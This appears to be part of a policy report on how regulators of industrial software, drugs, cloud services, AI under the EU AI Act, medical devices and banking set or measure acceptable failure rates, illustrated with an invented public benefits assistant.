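The standard treats random and systematic faults differently. A valve sticks or a relay burns out at random, and engineers can calculate how often from records of similar parts. A mistake in the specification or the code is systematic, so the same circumstances produce the same failure every time. For systematic faults, the standard mainly prescribes development and checking methods, which become more demanding as the level rises. A SIL 3 label on software therefore usually means its developers used the methods for SIL 3, not that anyone has measured a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

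The standard also recommends statistical testing of software, and engineers disagree about whether that makes sense. Daniels and Tudor object that software does not corrode or wear out, and that its past behaviour can mislead. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run correctly for 35,040 hours, and fail on 29 February 2020. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) call this a textbook sampling mistake, because the tester should have drawn from all the dates on which the program would run. Daniels and Tudor also cite nearly 30 years of good experience with DO-178. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a vague statistical argument.

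Littlewood and Strigini have the stronger argument when the target is modest. Their example is the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. It was allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands because other protections, including a hard-wired system, backed it up. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software met this limit. Both sides agree that testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ before a system enters service. The benefits agency's limit of 0.5%, or 5 in 1,000, is looser than Sizewell B's, so the number of tests required is not necessarily the obstacle.

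The harder problem is defining failure. Engineers can specify when a reactor has to shut down. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) explain that traditional methods need a specification linking each input to the right output, which AI systems lack. For example, nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a person. Locherer and colleagues propose a safety case whose claims engineers keep checking during operation. If a detector missed a person in five successive frames, say, that would show that a claim in the safety case no longer held, and the engineers would have to find out why.

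### Side effects per person treated

Drug companies in the European Union sort side effects into standard frequency classes:

| Class | People affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| Not known | The data do not allow an estimate |

Patient leaflets print the number beside the frequency word, as in "may affect up to 1 in 10 people". This format worked best in the experiments on intelligence reports.

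The first figures on a drug's side effects come from clinical trials. Researchers record what happens to the people who take the drug and, in most large trials, to a comparison group who do not, since some people would have had symptoms such as headaches anyway. If a side effect turns up after approval but never appeared in the trials, under European guidelines the company divides 3 by the number of people studied, which gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate. With no cases among 3,600 people, the bound is 1 in 1,200, so the company has to list the side effect as rare, although the true rate could be far lower.

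Clinical trials are too small to find the rarest harms. About 12,000 people had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in the trials behind its first European approval. By 4 April 2021, after about 34 million people had received it in Europe, the European Medicines Agency had 222 reports of clots in unusual veins of the brain and abdomen, or about one report per 150,000 people. At that rate, fewer than 0.1 cases would be expected among the trial participants who received the vaccine. The agency added the clots to the product information as a very rare side effect and judged that the benefits still outweighed the risks.

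This estimate was possible because health services had counted the vaccinations. Doctors and patients report only some side effects, and often nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug. For some side effects, the company can therefore only list the frequency as "not known", which is more informative than calling the risk low.

Drug regulators do not set a general maximum for each class. Patients accept very common hair loss from chemotherapy but would not accept it from a hay fever tablet. Regulators use the rates to inform a judgement about benefit and harm, which they still make and explain in words.

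### Error budgets in cloud services

A cloud provider sets a service-level objective, which is a target for how well a service should work over a period. If the target is 99.9% availability over 30 days, the calculation is:

$$30 \times 24 \times 60 \times 0.001 = 43.2 \text{ minutes}$$

A cloud service with a 99.9% availability target may be down for 43.2 minutes in 30 days. Engineers call this allowance the error budget, a term Google popularised. At 99.99%, the budget is 4.3 minutes. After a half-hour outage, a team with the 99.9% target has 13.2 minutes left. Many teams that use up their budget stop releasing new features and work on reliability until the service recovers. The target therefore has a consequence that everyone agreed on beforehand, which many safety statements lack.

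However, monitoring software typically counts a request as failed only if it returns an error or takes too long. When the benefits assistant wrongly turns a carer away, its reply arrives promptly and without an error code, so the software records a success. An AI service could therefore meet a 99.9% availability target even if half of its answers were wrong.

The agency could instead treat the 5,000 wrongful refusals a year that its limit permits as an error budget. But wrongful refusals are harder to count than server outages, which software detects automatically, because somebody has to read a conversation to find out that a refusal was wrong. The word "budget" also suggests that the agency may use all of it. Cloud engineers are happy to use all of theirs, because a more reliable service costs more and releases new features more slowly, but a carers' charity would object to treating wrongful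 refusals as an allowance to be used up.

### How low is low enough?

British safety law can require a company to reduce a risk that is already below the maximum limit. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes risks as unacceptable, broadly acceptable or, in between, tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces these three regions to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

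HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry and suggests boundaries in terms of one person's risk of death per year:

| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The upper limit is stricter for the public because other people impose the risk on them. Between the upper and lower limits, a company must add a further safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

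Suppose the same test applied to the benefits assistant, whose wrongful refusals cost claimants €270,000 per million conversations. Telephoning everyone it turns away would save claimants €150,000 and cost the agency €200,000. The calls would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, but under ALARP the agency would probably have to make them, because a cost one-third higher than the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. This duty would apply even though the assistant's failure rate of 0.12% is already well below the 0.5% limit.

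HSE's boundaries are guidelines, and companies often show that a risk is ALARP by following recognised good practice, without calculating anything. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* applies the three regions to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". So HSE also accepts qualitative arguments, although it is known for its numerical limits.

### Which comparison suits AI

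Drugs are probably the best comparison for language models, because developers of both have to measure failure rates on a sample and keep measuring once millions of people use the product. Chemists cannot work out from a molecule how many people will get a rash. The frequency classes for drug side effects also include "not known", so a company does not have to invent a figure.

The comparison with drugs fails when the product changes. A tablet has the same ingredients next year, so evidence about it accumulates, whereas a provider can replace a language model overnight and make the old test results obsolete. Cloud services are a better comparison here, because their engineers measure continuously and expect frequent releases. A drug also has a short list of approved uses, while people ask a general chatbot about anything from tax to chest pain, and some deliberately try to make it misbehave.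 Errors are also harder to notice than a side effect such as a rash, because the carer does not know that the assistant was wrong.

Sizewell B may be a closer comparison for an AI system with one narrow job. Its engineers had a clear definition of failure, a limit they could test, and other protections in case the software failed. It is also the only case in these four industries that closely matches the proposal for AI, because it had both a measured failure rate for safety software and a limit fixed beforehand. Drug regulators have measured rates but no general limit, and aviation sets limits without measuring its software's failure rate.

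## What European law asks of high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI to be tested in a similar way to the software at Sizewell B, which engineers tested against a failure limit fixed beforehand. But under the Act the provider chooses the limit, and no one is required to express residual risk as a number.

Two groups of systems count as high-risk. One is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. The other is stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Generative AI can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, gives generative AI its own code in the list of technologies that outside assessors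 can seek authorisation for. However, a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because people ask it about benefits. The models behind such chatbots are covered by separate rules, including a Code of Practice.

The invented benefits assistant is probably high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, and the agency could argue that the assistant only does preparatory work because the decision still follows a formal application. That argument looks weak, because a carer who believes the assistant when it wrongly says she is ineligible will not apply, so its answer has in effect decided her case. The exemption also never covers systems that profile people, and an assistant that uses personal data to assess entitlement arguably does so.

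### What each article requires

| Article | The provider's duty | Would words alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| 9(5) | Reduce residual risks until they are acceptable | Yes, with documented reasons |
| 9(8) | Test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed beforehand | No |
| 13 and 15 | Declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use | No |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance in use | No, but the data need not include a failure rate |
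| 73 | Report serious incidents | Yes |

Under Article 9(5), the provider must take measures so that the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this or set an acceptable level. Since the provider runs the risk management process, the provider judges first. The Act's definition of risk includes probability, which can be expressed in words. The agency could therefore call the risk of wrongful refusals "low", but only if it had identified the hazards, estimated the risks and documented why the remaining risk was acceptable.

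The Commission's 2021 proposal would also have required providers to tell users about residual risks. The final Act omits that provision. Providers must still describe circumstances that may lead to risks, but they can do that without stating how much risk remains.

Article 9(8), the most numerical provision, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. "Low" is not a probabilistic threshold, so the agency needs to set a figure, such as its limit of 0.5%, before the test.

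The provider still has a lot of freedom. It could choose overall accuracy as its metric, which would let correct phone numbers offset wrongful refusals. Article 9 also doesn't mention sample size or confidence. If the agency tested 50 conversations and found no wrongful refusals, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate would still be about 5.8%, more than ten times the limit. A regulator could object that such a test was inadequate, but would have to rely on general words like "appropriate".

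The Act also leaves unclear whether the threshold in Article 9(8) has to be the acceptance criterion for residual risk. Article 9(6) supports that reading, because it requires testing to ensure that a system complies with all the requirements in that part of the Act, including acceptable residual risk. Providers would then have to test residual risk too, at least where a test is possible. But Article 9(5) requires residual risk to be judged acceptable, and a judgement fits badly with a simple pass or fail. A provider could plausibly test accuracy numerically and then judge residual risk qualitatively.

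Articles 13 and 15 require the provider to state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use, so a description such as "highly accurate" would not be enough. Providers of most stand-alone systems must also put their instructions in a public EU database. A carers' charity could look up the declared figure there, though accuracy is not the same as the rate of wrongful refusals. The Act requires performance figures for particular groups only "when appropriate".

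Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data as long as the system is in use. The Commission originally had the power to impose a template for the monitoring plan, which could have included a field for failure rates. The European Parliament and Council removed that power to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

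Article 73 requires providers to report individual serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The report describes what happened and what the provider did about it, but it doesn't have to state how much the system was used, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

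### The dates after the 2026 amendment

Stand-alone high-risk systems were due to come under these rules on 2 August 2026. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities, so the EU postponed the rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the original date. It is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and its text gives these dates:

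| Systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amendment postponed the chapter that contains Articles 9, 13 and 15. It did not delay Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. In practice, those two articles have little to apply to yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed.

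The benefits assistant was already in use in September 2026, so the agency would have until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changed the design on or after 2 December 2027. Replacing the language model would probably count as a significant change. A private company with an existing system has no final deadline while the design stays the same, and it can keep selling new units of the same type and model. Some of the systems with the least supporting evidence could therefore stay outside the rules for years, although few AI products go that long without a redesign.

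The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's main regime. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### How standards give a presumption of conformity

Terms like "acceptable" and "appropriate" are too vague for an engineer to work from, so the EU relies on standards for the details. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on such a standard are then automatically deemed compliant with the corresponding law.

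This presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can still try to show that a system breaks the law. Providers may ignore the standard, but they must then prove compliance another way. Most will probably follow it, so its contents matter almost as much as those of the Act.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, on quality management systems, as the first standard supporting the Act. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It is the only AI standard to have reached this stage. EN 18286 applies to every sector and covers how a provider organises its work, so a provider with excellent procedures could still have a system that fails too often.

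The relevant standard for residual risk, prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, is still a draft. The enquiry among national standards bodies opened on 7 May 2026, and the German edition was open for public comment until 11 November. The planned publication date is 30 March 2027. The reference to EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal about three months after that standard was adopted. If prEN 18228 takes as long, providers of stand-alone systems will have roughly five months to use it before their deadline.

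### What prEN 18228 would require

The draft sets out a process that runs from criteria to overall residual risk:

1. Management adopts a policy for setting acceptability criteria, and the provider sets criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk.
2. The provider analyses the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, and estimates the risk from each.
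3. It compares each estimate with the criteria.
4. It tests the system under a written plan, sometimes in real-world conditions.
5. It applies risk controls, verifies that they work, and evaluates the residual risk of each hazard.
6. It evaluates the overall residual risk.
7. It reviews the whole process and keeps collecting information once the system is on the market.

The benefits agency followed this order when it fixed its 0.5% limit before testing. The scope of the draft requires providers to establish objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An agency that chose 5% would therefore have to defend that figure without a prescribed level to refer to.

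Under the draft, a criterion can be objective without being numerical. The draft defines objective evidence as data supporting "the existence or verity of something", which can come from observation, measurement, tests or other means. Its notes add that severity need not have a numerical measure, that performance can relate to qualitative findings, and that a test report "may" contain statistical analysis. An inspector could check a criterion such as "a human adviser checks every refusal before the claimant sees it", even though it contains no rate. "The residual risk must be low" is harder to defend as objective, because two inspectors could disagree about it given the same evidence. The draft would therefore make the vaguest statements harder to justify, but it would not require a failure rate.

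Two of its annexes deal with the hardest parts of setting criteria. Annex C covers fundamental rights, including how protection varies between rights and how to set criteria for interference with them. Annex D, which is one page of a draft of about 70, covers objective evidence for the criteria. Both annexes are informative, so providers don't have to follow them.

The people who bear the risk may have little influence on the criteria. The draft calls consultation "useful" for taking different views into account when providers define the criteria, and it lists advocacy groups among those who can represent affected people. A carers' charity would qualify, but the definition does not give it a right to be heard. The charity could also try to influence the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that AI standards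 can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with comments held over for the next version. If prEN 18228 skips the vote, a demand for stricter criteria might not affect the first edition. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are made.

### As far as possible, or as far as is reasonable?

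The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue that this test is unworkable, especially if authorities read it narrowly. They prefer the European Parliament's amendments, which required residual risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, and they draw on negligence law and medical device regulation to explain what is reasonable.

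A well-known formula from American negligence law shows what difference this makes. Someone is negligent if they omit a precaution for which

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a redesign of the benefits assistant had the same cost and benefit as telephoning everyone it turns away, €200,000 and €150,000. The burden is greater than the expected loss, so the agency could reasonably leave the design alone, whereas ALARP would probably require the change. If "as far as possible" ignores cost altogether, the agency would certainly have to make it.

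On that strict reading, the rule sets no clear limit on how far a risk must be reduced. The agency could remove the risk of the language model misrecording a fact by going back to an online form. Almost any use of a language model would break the rule if a safer but clumsier alternative existed. EU law on medical devices avoids this problem by stating that reducing a risk as far as possible must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk, but the AI Act contains no such statement.

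There is still a case for the strict version, because reasonableness lets the agency weigh its own costs against other people's losses, and the agency estimates both. It could overstate the cost of a redesign or underestimate how many carers give up. Fraser and Bello y Villarino partly answer this objection by insisting that regulators give detailed guidance or take part in the judgement, and that affected people have a meaningful say.

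The strict test also requires fewer numbers. An inspector can check whether the agency has done everything possible by looking for a safeguard it left out, without knowing the failure rate. To judge whether the agency acted reasonably, the inspector needs at least a rough idea of how much harm that safeguard would prevent. Anyone who wants regulators to ask for failure rates therefore has a reason to favour the reasonableness test, even though it is more lenient.

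The final Act doesn't settle the dispute. Providers must reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", which sounds strict and doesn't mention cost. But Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and Article 8 lets them take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. Providers and campaigners can therefore each cite wording that supports their side. The Commission's guidelines on these articles may narrow the gap, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

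### Can interference with a right have a tolerable rate?

The Act applies the same risk management process to fundamental rights as to health and safety. A medical device provider can estimate how often the device injures patients, but it is less clear what the agency should estimate for privacy or dignity.

The first difficulty is that prEN 18228 counts interference with a right as a harm, even if it causes no detriment and the person never finds out. If the assistant unlawfully keeps transcripts of every conversation, it interferes with the privacy of everyone who uses it. The probability of harm is 100%, and sampling conversations adds nothing because the question is whether keeping the transcripts is lawful.

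Tolerability is harder still. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, where the law allows some interference. For an absolute right, such as freedom from inhuman treatment, the only legally tolerable rate of violations is zero, which no finite test can demonstrate. For a qualified right, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires a limitation to have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. A low frequency of interference may help to show that a limitation is proportionate, but the limitation still needs a basis in law.

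In 2020, the district court in The Hague ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The court found that the legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough and did not strike a fair balance between privacy and fighting fraud, problems that a lower error rate would not have solved.

Probability still has a place in protecting rights. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires security measures that reflect the "likelihood and severity" of risks to people's rights. If the assistant has a lawful basis for handling personal data but occasionally shows one claimant another's details, the agency can define that failure, count it and set a limit. The limit would not make any particular leak lawful, but it would help the agency decide whether its safeguards were good enough to keep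 running the system.

Counting failures helps most with discrimination. Suppose 500 of the agency's 5,000 test conversations came from disabled claimants, who received four of the six wrongful refusals. Their failure rate would be 0.8%, against 0.04% for everyone else, yet the overall rate of 0.12% would still be below the 0.5% limit. EU equality law accepts statistics as evidence of indirect discrimination, but whether a difference is justified remains a legal judgement.

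Kaminski's doubt about applying probabilistic thresholds to dignity is sound, within limits. The best approach is probably to decide in words whether a use of AI is lawful at all, and then measure how often a lawful system breaks the rules it is supposed to follow, because a single acceptable rate for "fundamental rights" would not distinguish an unlawful policy from an occasional mistake.

### Who chooses the numbers

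For most stand-alone systems, the provider also assesses conformity. The benefits agency would define a wrongful refusal, choose the metric, set the threshold, run the test and declare that the assistant complied. Outside assessors mainly check some biometric systems and regulated products that already need outside assessment. Levy and Perl's proposal differs most from the Act in having an authority, rather than the provider, choose the acceptable failure probability.

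Authorities can challenge the provider's choices later. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, including signed and dated test reports, and hand it over on request. An authority can demand changes even to a system that complies with the Act if it finds that the system still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An inspector might reject a limit of 5% for wrongful refusals, but would have no official figure to compare it with, and inspectors in two countries could reach different conclusions.

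European law is not clearly moving towards numerical requirements. The duties to test against probabilistic thresholds and to declare accuracy were already in the 2021 proposal, and the most recent test of residual risk, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, contains no number. The European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. According to the amendment's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. "Demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs evidence, and a measured failure rate would be an obvious way to provide it, but the lawmakers did not specify how low that rate must be.

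## What medical, banking and road-safety regulators ask

A regulator that oversees one industry can be more specific than a law like the AI Act, which covers both recruitment software and lifts. In the United States, the medical regulator already receives measured error rates for AI that classifies images, and it has begun to consider how to test AI that gives open-ended advice. US bank regulators loosened their guidance on models in April 2026 and excluded generative AI from it. Road-safety regulators collect reports of driverless-car crashes. Researchers have combined these reports with mileage to produce the closest thing AI has to a reported failure rate.

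### Error rates for a device that classifies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before companies can sell them. Sensitivity and specificity describe the errors of AI that classifies people as having a disease or not. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the device detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the device correctly clears.

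The FDA authorised one such device, IDx-DR, in 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and tells a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. The manufacturer tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics, and expert graders used more detailed images of the same eyes to establish who had the disease. These are the results for the 819 people with complete data:

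| Group | People | Correct results | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 198 | 173 | Sensitivity 87.4% | About 82–92% |
| Without the disease | 621 | 556 | Specificity 89.5% | About 87–92% |

IDx-DR therefore missed 12.6% of people with the disease, and the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. Abràmoff and colleagues, who published the trial in 2018, had set a sensitivity target of 85%. The measured sensitivity was above the target, but the interval extends below it, so the trial does not rule out a true sensitivity of 83%.

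In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, a device with these rates would miss about 13 people in every 1,000 it screened. It would correctly refer 87 and wrongly refer 94, so more than half of its referrals would be mistaken. A report could describe the same misses as 12.6% of patients with the disease or 1.3% of all patients screened.

The FDA requires manufacturers of later devices of this type to measure both rates. Its rule sets no minimum, so reviewers judge whether the rates are good enough for the disease and the device's intended use.

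The figures also cover only the device's answers, not what happens to patients. *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a study of almost 1,400 FDA-authorised AI devices. Companies had validated nearly all of them only on accuracy or other surrogate measures. A missed case of retinopathy may do no harm if the next screening catches it, but the IDx-DR trial did not follow patients for long enough to show whether missed cases led to harm.

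### A discussion paper on generative AI

The IDx-DR trial was possible because the device answers one question and graders could establish the right answer. A chatbot that discusses symptoms can receive almost any question. The FDA acknowledges that tests designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

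In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on the problem and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is not guidance, even in draft. The agency states on its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not proposing any change of policy or telling manufacturers what evidence it will expect. It also leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. Formal policy could be years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance only years later, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

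The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, mentions one, UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to talk to patients, but a fixed protocol determines the treatment and a clinician supervises. The benefits assistant has a similar design, since its eligibility calculator works out the entitlement.

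The discussion paper contains a grid for ranking the risk of each function. One axis is how independently the function acts: it may give information, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other is how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives some of the FDA's examples:

| What the function does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
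|---|---|---|
| Directs the user | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to a piece of advice would not lower its risk ranking. A function might also rank as higher-risk if patients use it, because they are less able than clinicians to notice a mistake.

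In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability and severity of harm. As a device becomes more independent, people have fewer chances to catch its errors, so harm becomes more likely. In Srivastava's formula, independence raises the chance that a failure leads to harm but doesn't affect how often the device fails. Two chatbots that advise on chest pain would have the same place on the grid even if one was wrong ten times as often, so the grid cannot replace a failure rate.

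The boundaries on the grid are also vague. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because manufacturers could otherwise place similar devices in different categories. The Chamber also worries that if regulation differs sharply between neighbouring categories, companies will design with the boundaries in mind instead of the risk. The benefits agency's matrix had the same weakness, because its rating depended on where the threshold for "rare" was set.

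### Benchmarks, then patients

The FDA's possible approach to testing has two stages, loosely based on how doctors qualify. The first is benchmarking, in which the manufacturer runs the finished device through large sets of test cases without involving patients. A good score for the underlying language model alone would not be enough.

Innolitics lists ten elements that benchmarks could cover. They include how soon a device recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, whether it stays within its role when a user tries to manipulate it, and whether it gets doses right for a patient's weight. The list also includes performance across dialects and literacy levels, and false confidence about disputed medical facts. Manufacturers would set their methods and acceptance criteria beforehand, and the people who judge the answers would be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's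 developer. The FDA is also open to AI judges, whose reliability depends on how well they recognise failures.

A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss a heart attack, so the FDA would count unnecessary alarms as failures along with missed emergencies. A manufacturer would need to report at least two rates, as with sensitivity and specificity, because it could improve either one by making the other worse.

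The second stage, clinical confirmation, tests the device in real or realistic care. The FDA describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

1. The manufacturer runs the device on data from past patients.
2. The device runs alongside live care, but clinicians do not see its outputs.
3. Actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients in a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

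A low-risk device might need only the first or second. Beyond that, the FDA has not settled how much evidence is enough. Covington points out that the agency does not explain how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring, and the FDA asks how manufacturers should choose sample sizes and endpoints.

More basically, Lenz points out that the FDA does not discuss how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Acceptance criteria should follow from those requirements, since a manufacturer cannot set a limit on wrong answers until it has decided which answers are wrong.

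The Chamber of Commerce objects to testing for general "competency", a term that might suggest a device has humanlike abilities. It wants manufacturers to test devices on particular tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to call for help, and to report where they are unreliable. This would also make failure rates easier to calculate, because a failure to recognise an emergency is much easier to define than a lack of competence.

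### As good as which clinician?

The FDA suggests human performance as a possible acceptance criterion for open-ended answers. A manufacturer might compare its device with a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or with "a median clinician in practice".

These comparisons can give opposite results. In an invented example, a panel agrees on how urgently each of 1,000 patients needs care. The median clinician agrees with the panel on 850 patients, and the device agrees on 870. The device is better than the median clinician, but it departs from the standard of care for 130 patients. If the panel is the comparator, somebody still has to decide whether 130 is too many.

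Comparing a device with the median clinician makes current practice the standard, but someone still has to measure the clinicians' error rate. If the device and a group of clinicians each misjudge 8% of a separate set of 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them is about 5 percentage points either way. The device could therefore be noticeably worse than the clinicians even though their measured error rates are the same.

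Patterns of error can also differ when error rates are equal. Mistakes vary among a thousand doctors, but a thousand clinics using the same device may all repeat one mistake, much like a systematic fault in industrial software.

The right comparison also depends on what care patients would otherwise get. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the FDA asks whether to compare some devices with that alternative, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. A chatbot that is worse than a doctor might still help someone who has no doctor. The agency also suggests that when a clinician uses the device, their combined performance may matter more than the device's performance alone.

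### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring once a device is on sale. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after every change to the underlying model. Independent clinicians might review samples of real conversations, and software might monitor for changes in the patients or in the device's performance.

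Innolitics strongly favours this trade. A study before sale covers one version of the device and one group of patients, whereas monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. Companies would also spend less before they had any revenue. Innolitics has campaigned for the change since 2024 and sells related services, but its point about versions is good.

However, monitoring detects failures only after they have reached patients. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 500, while clinicians review a random 100 each month. They would find one dangerous answer every five months on average, and by then about 100 patients would have received dangerous advice. Reviewers could find failures sooner by concentrating on risky conversations, but to estimate the overall rate they would then have to correct for how they chose the sample.

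It is unclear whether the FDA will trade some review before sale for more surveillance afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency's existing guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some questions about effectiveness, but that in practice the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they conflict. Targeted News Service reports that the Coalition for Health AI urged the FDA both to keep rigorous review before sale and to strengthen surveillance afterwards. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want manufacturers to be responsible for safety and performance.

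Device companies may want lighter review before sale without the duty to monitor that would come with it. When the FDA earlier asked how to monitor AI devices in use, industry groups opposed universal monitoring requirements, while patients wanted stronger reporting, according to Healthcare Dive. If companies won lighter review and also avoided a duty to monitor, the FDA would have less evidence both before and after sale.

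The FDA's ideas for generative AI point towards measured results, with criteria fixed in advance. They do not yet require a failure rate, and the measurements available when a device goes on sale could become weaker.

### US bank guidance leaves out generative AI

Banking regulators limit the failure rate of the models that banks build to measure their own trading risk. Under the international Basel rules, a bank uses its model to estimate a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three times in 250 trading days. Regulators accept up to four such days. From five upwards they can make the bank hold more capital, and at ten they presume that the model is faulty.

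This precision does not extend to banks' other models. The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in April 2026. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The part closest to measuring a failure rate is "outcomes analysis", comparing a model's outputs with what happened. Suppose a credit model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default, and 3% do. If the difference exceeds the bank's own threshold, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The regulators do not suggest a threshold. They also allow a bank with an urgent need to use a model before fully validating it, with closer monitoring or limits on its use.

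The banking regulators state that their guidance contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can plan and carry out tasks, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to work out suitable controls for these systems themselves. The guidance therefore applies to a conventional AI model that predicts whether a customer will repay a loan, but not to a chatbot that explains why the bank refused one. US regulators have not said what they would accept for the chatbot, so the exclusion does not show that they would accept "residual risk is low" from its owner. They have promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

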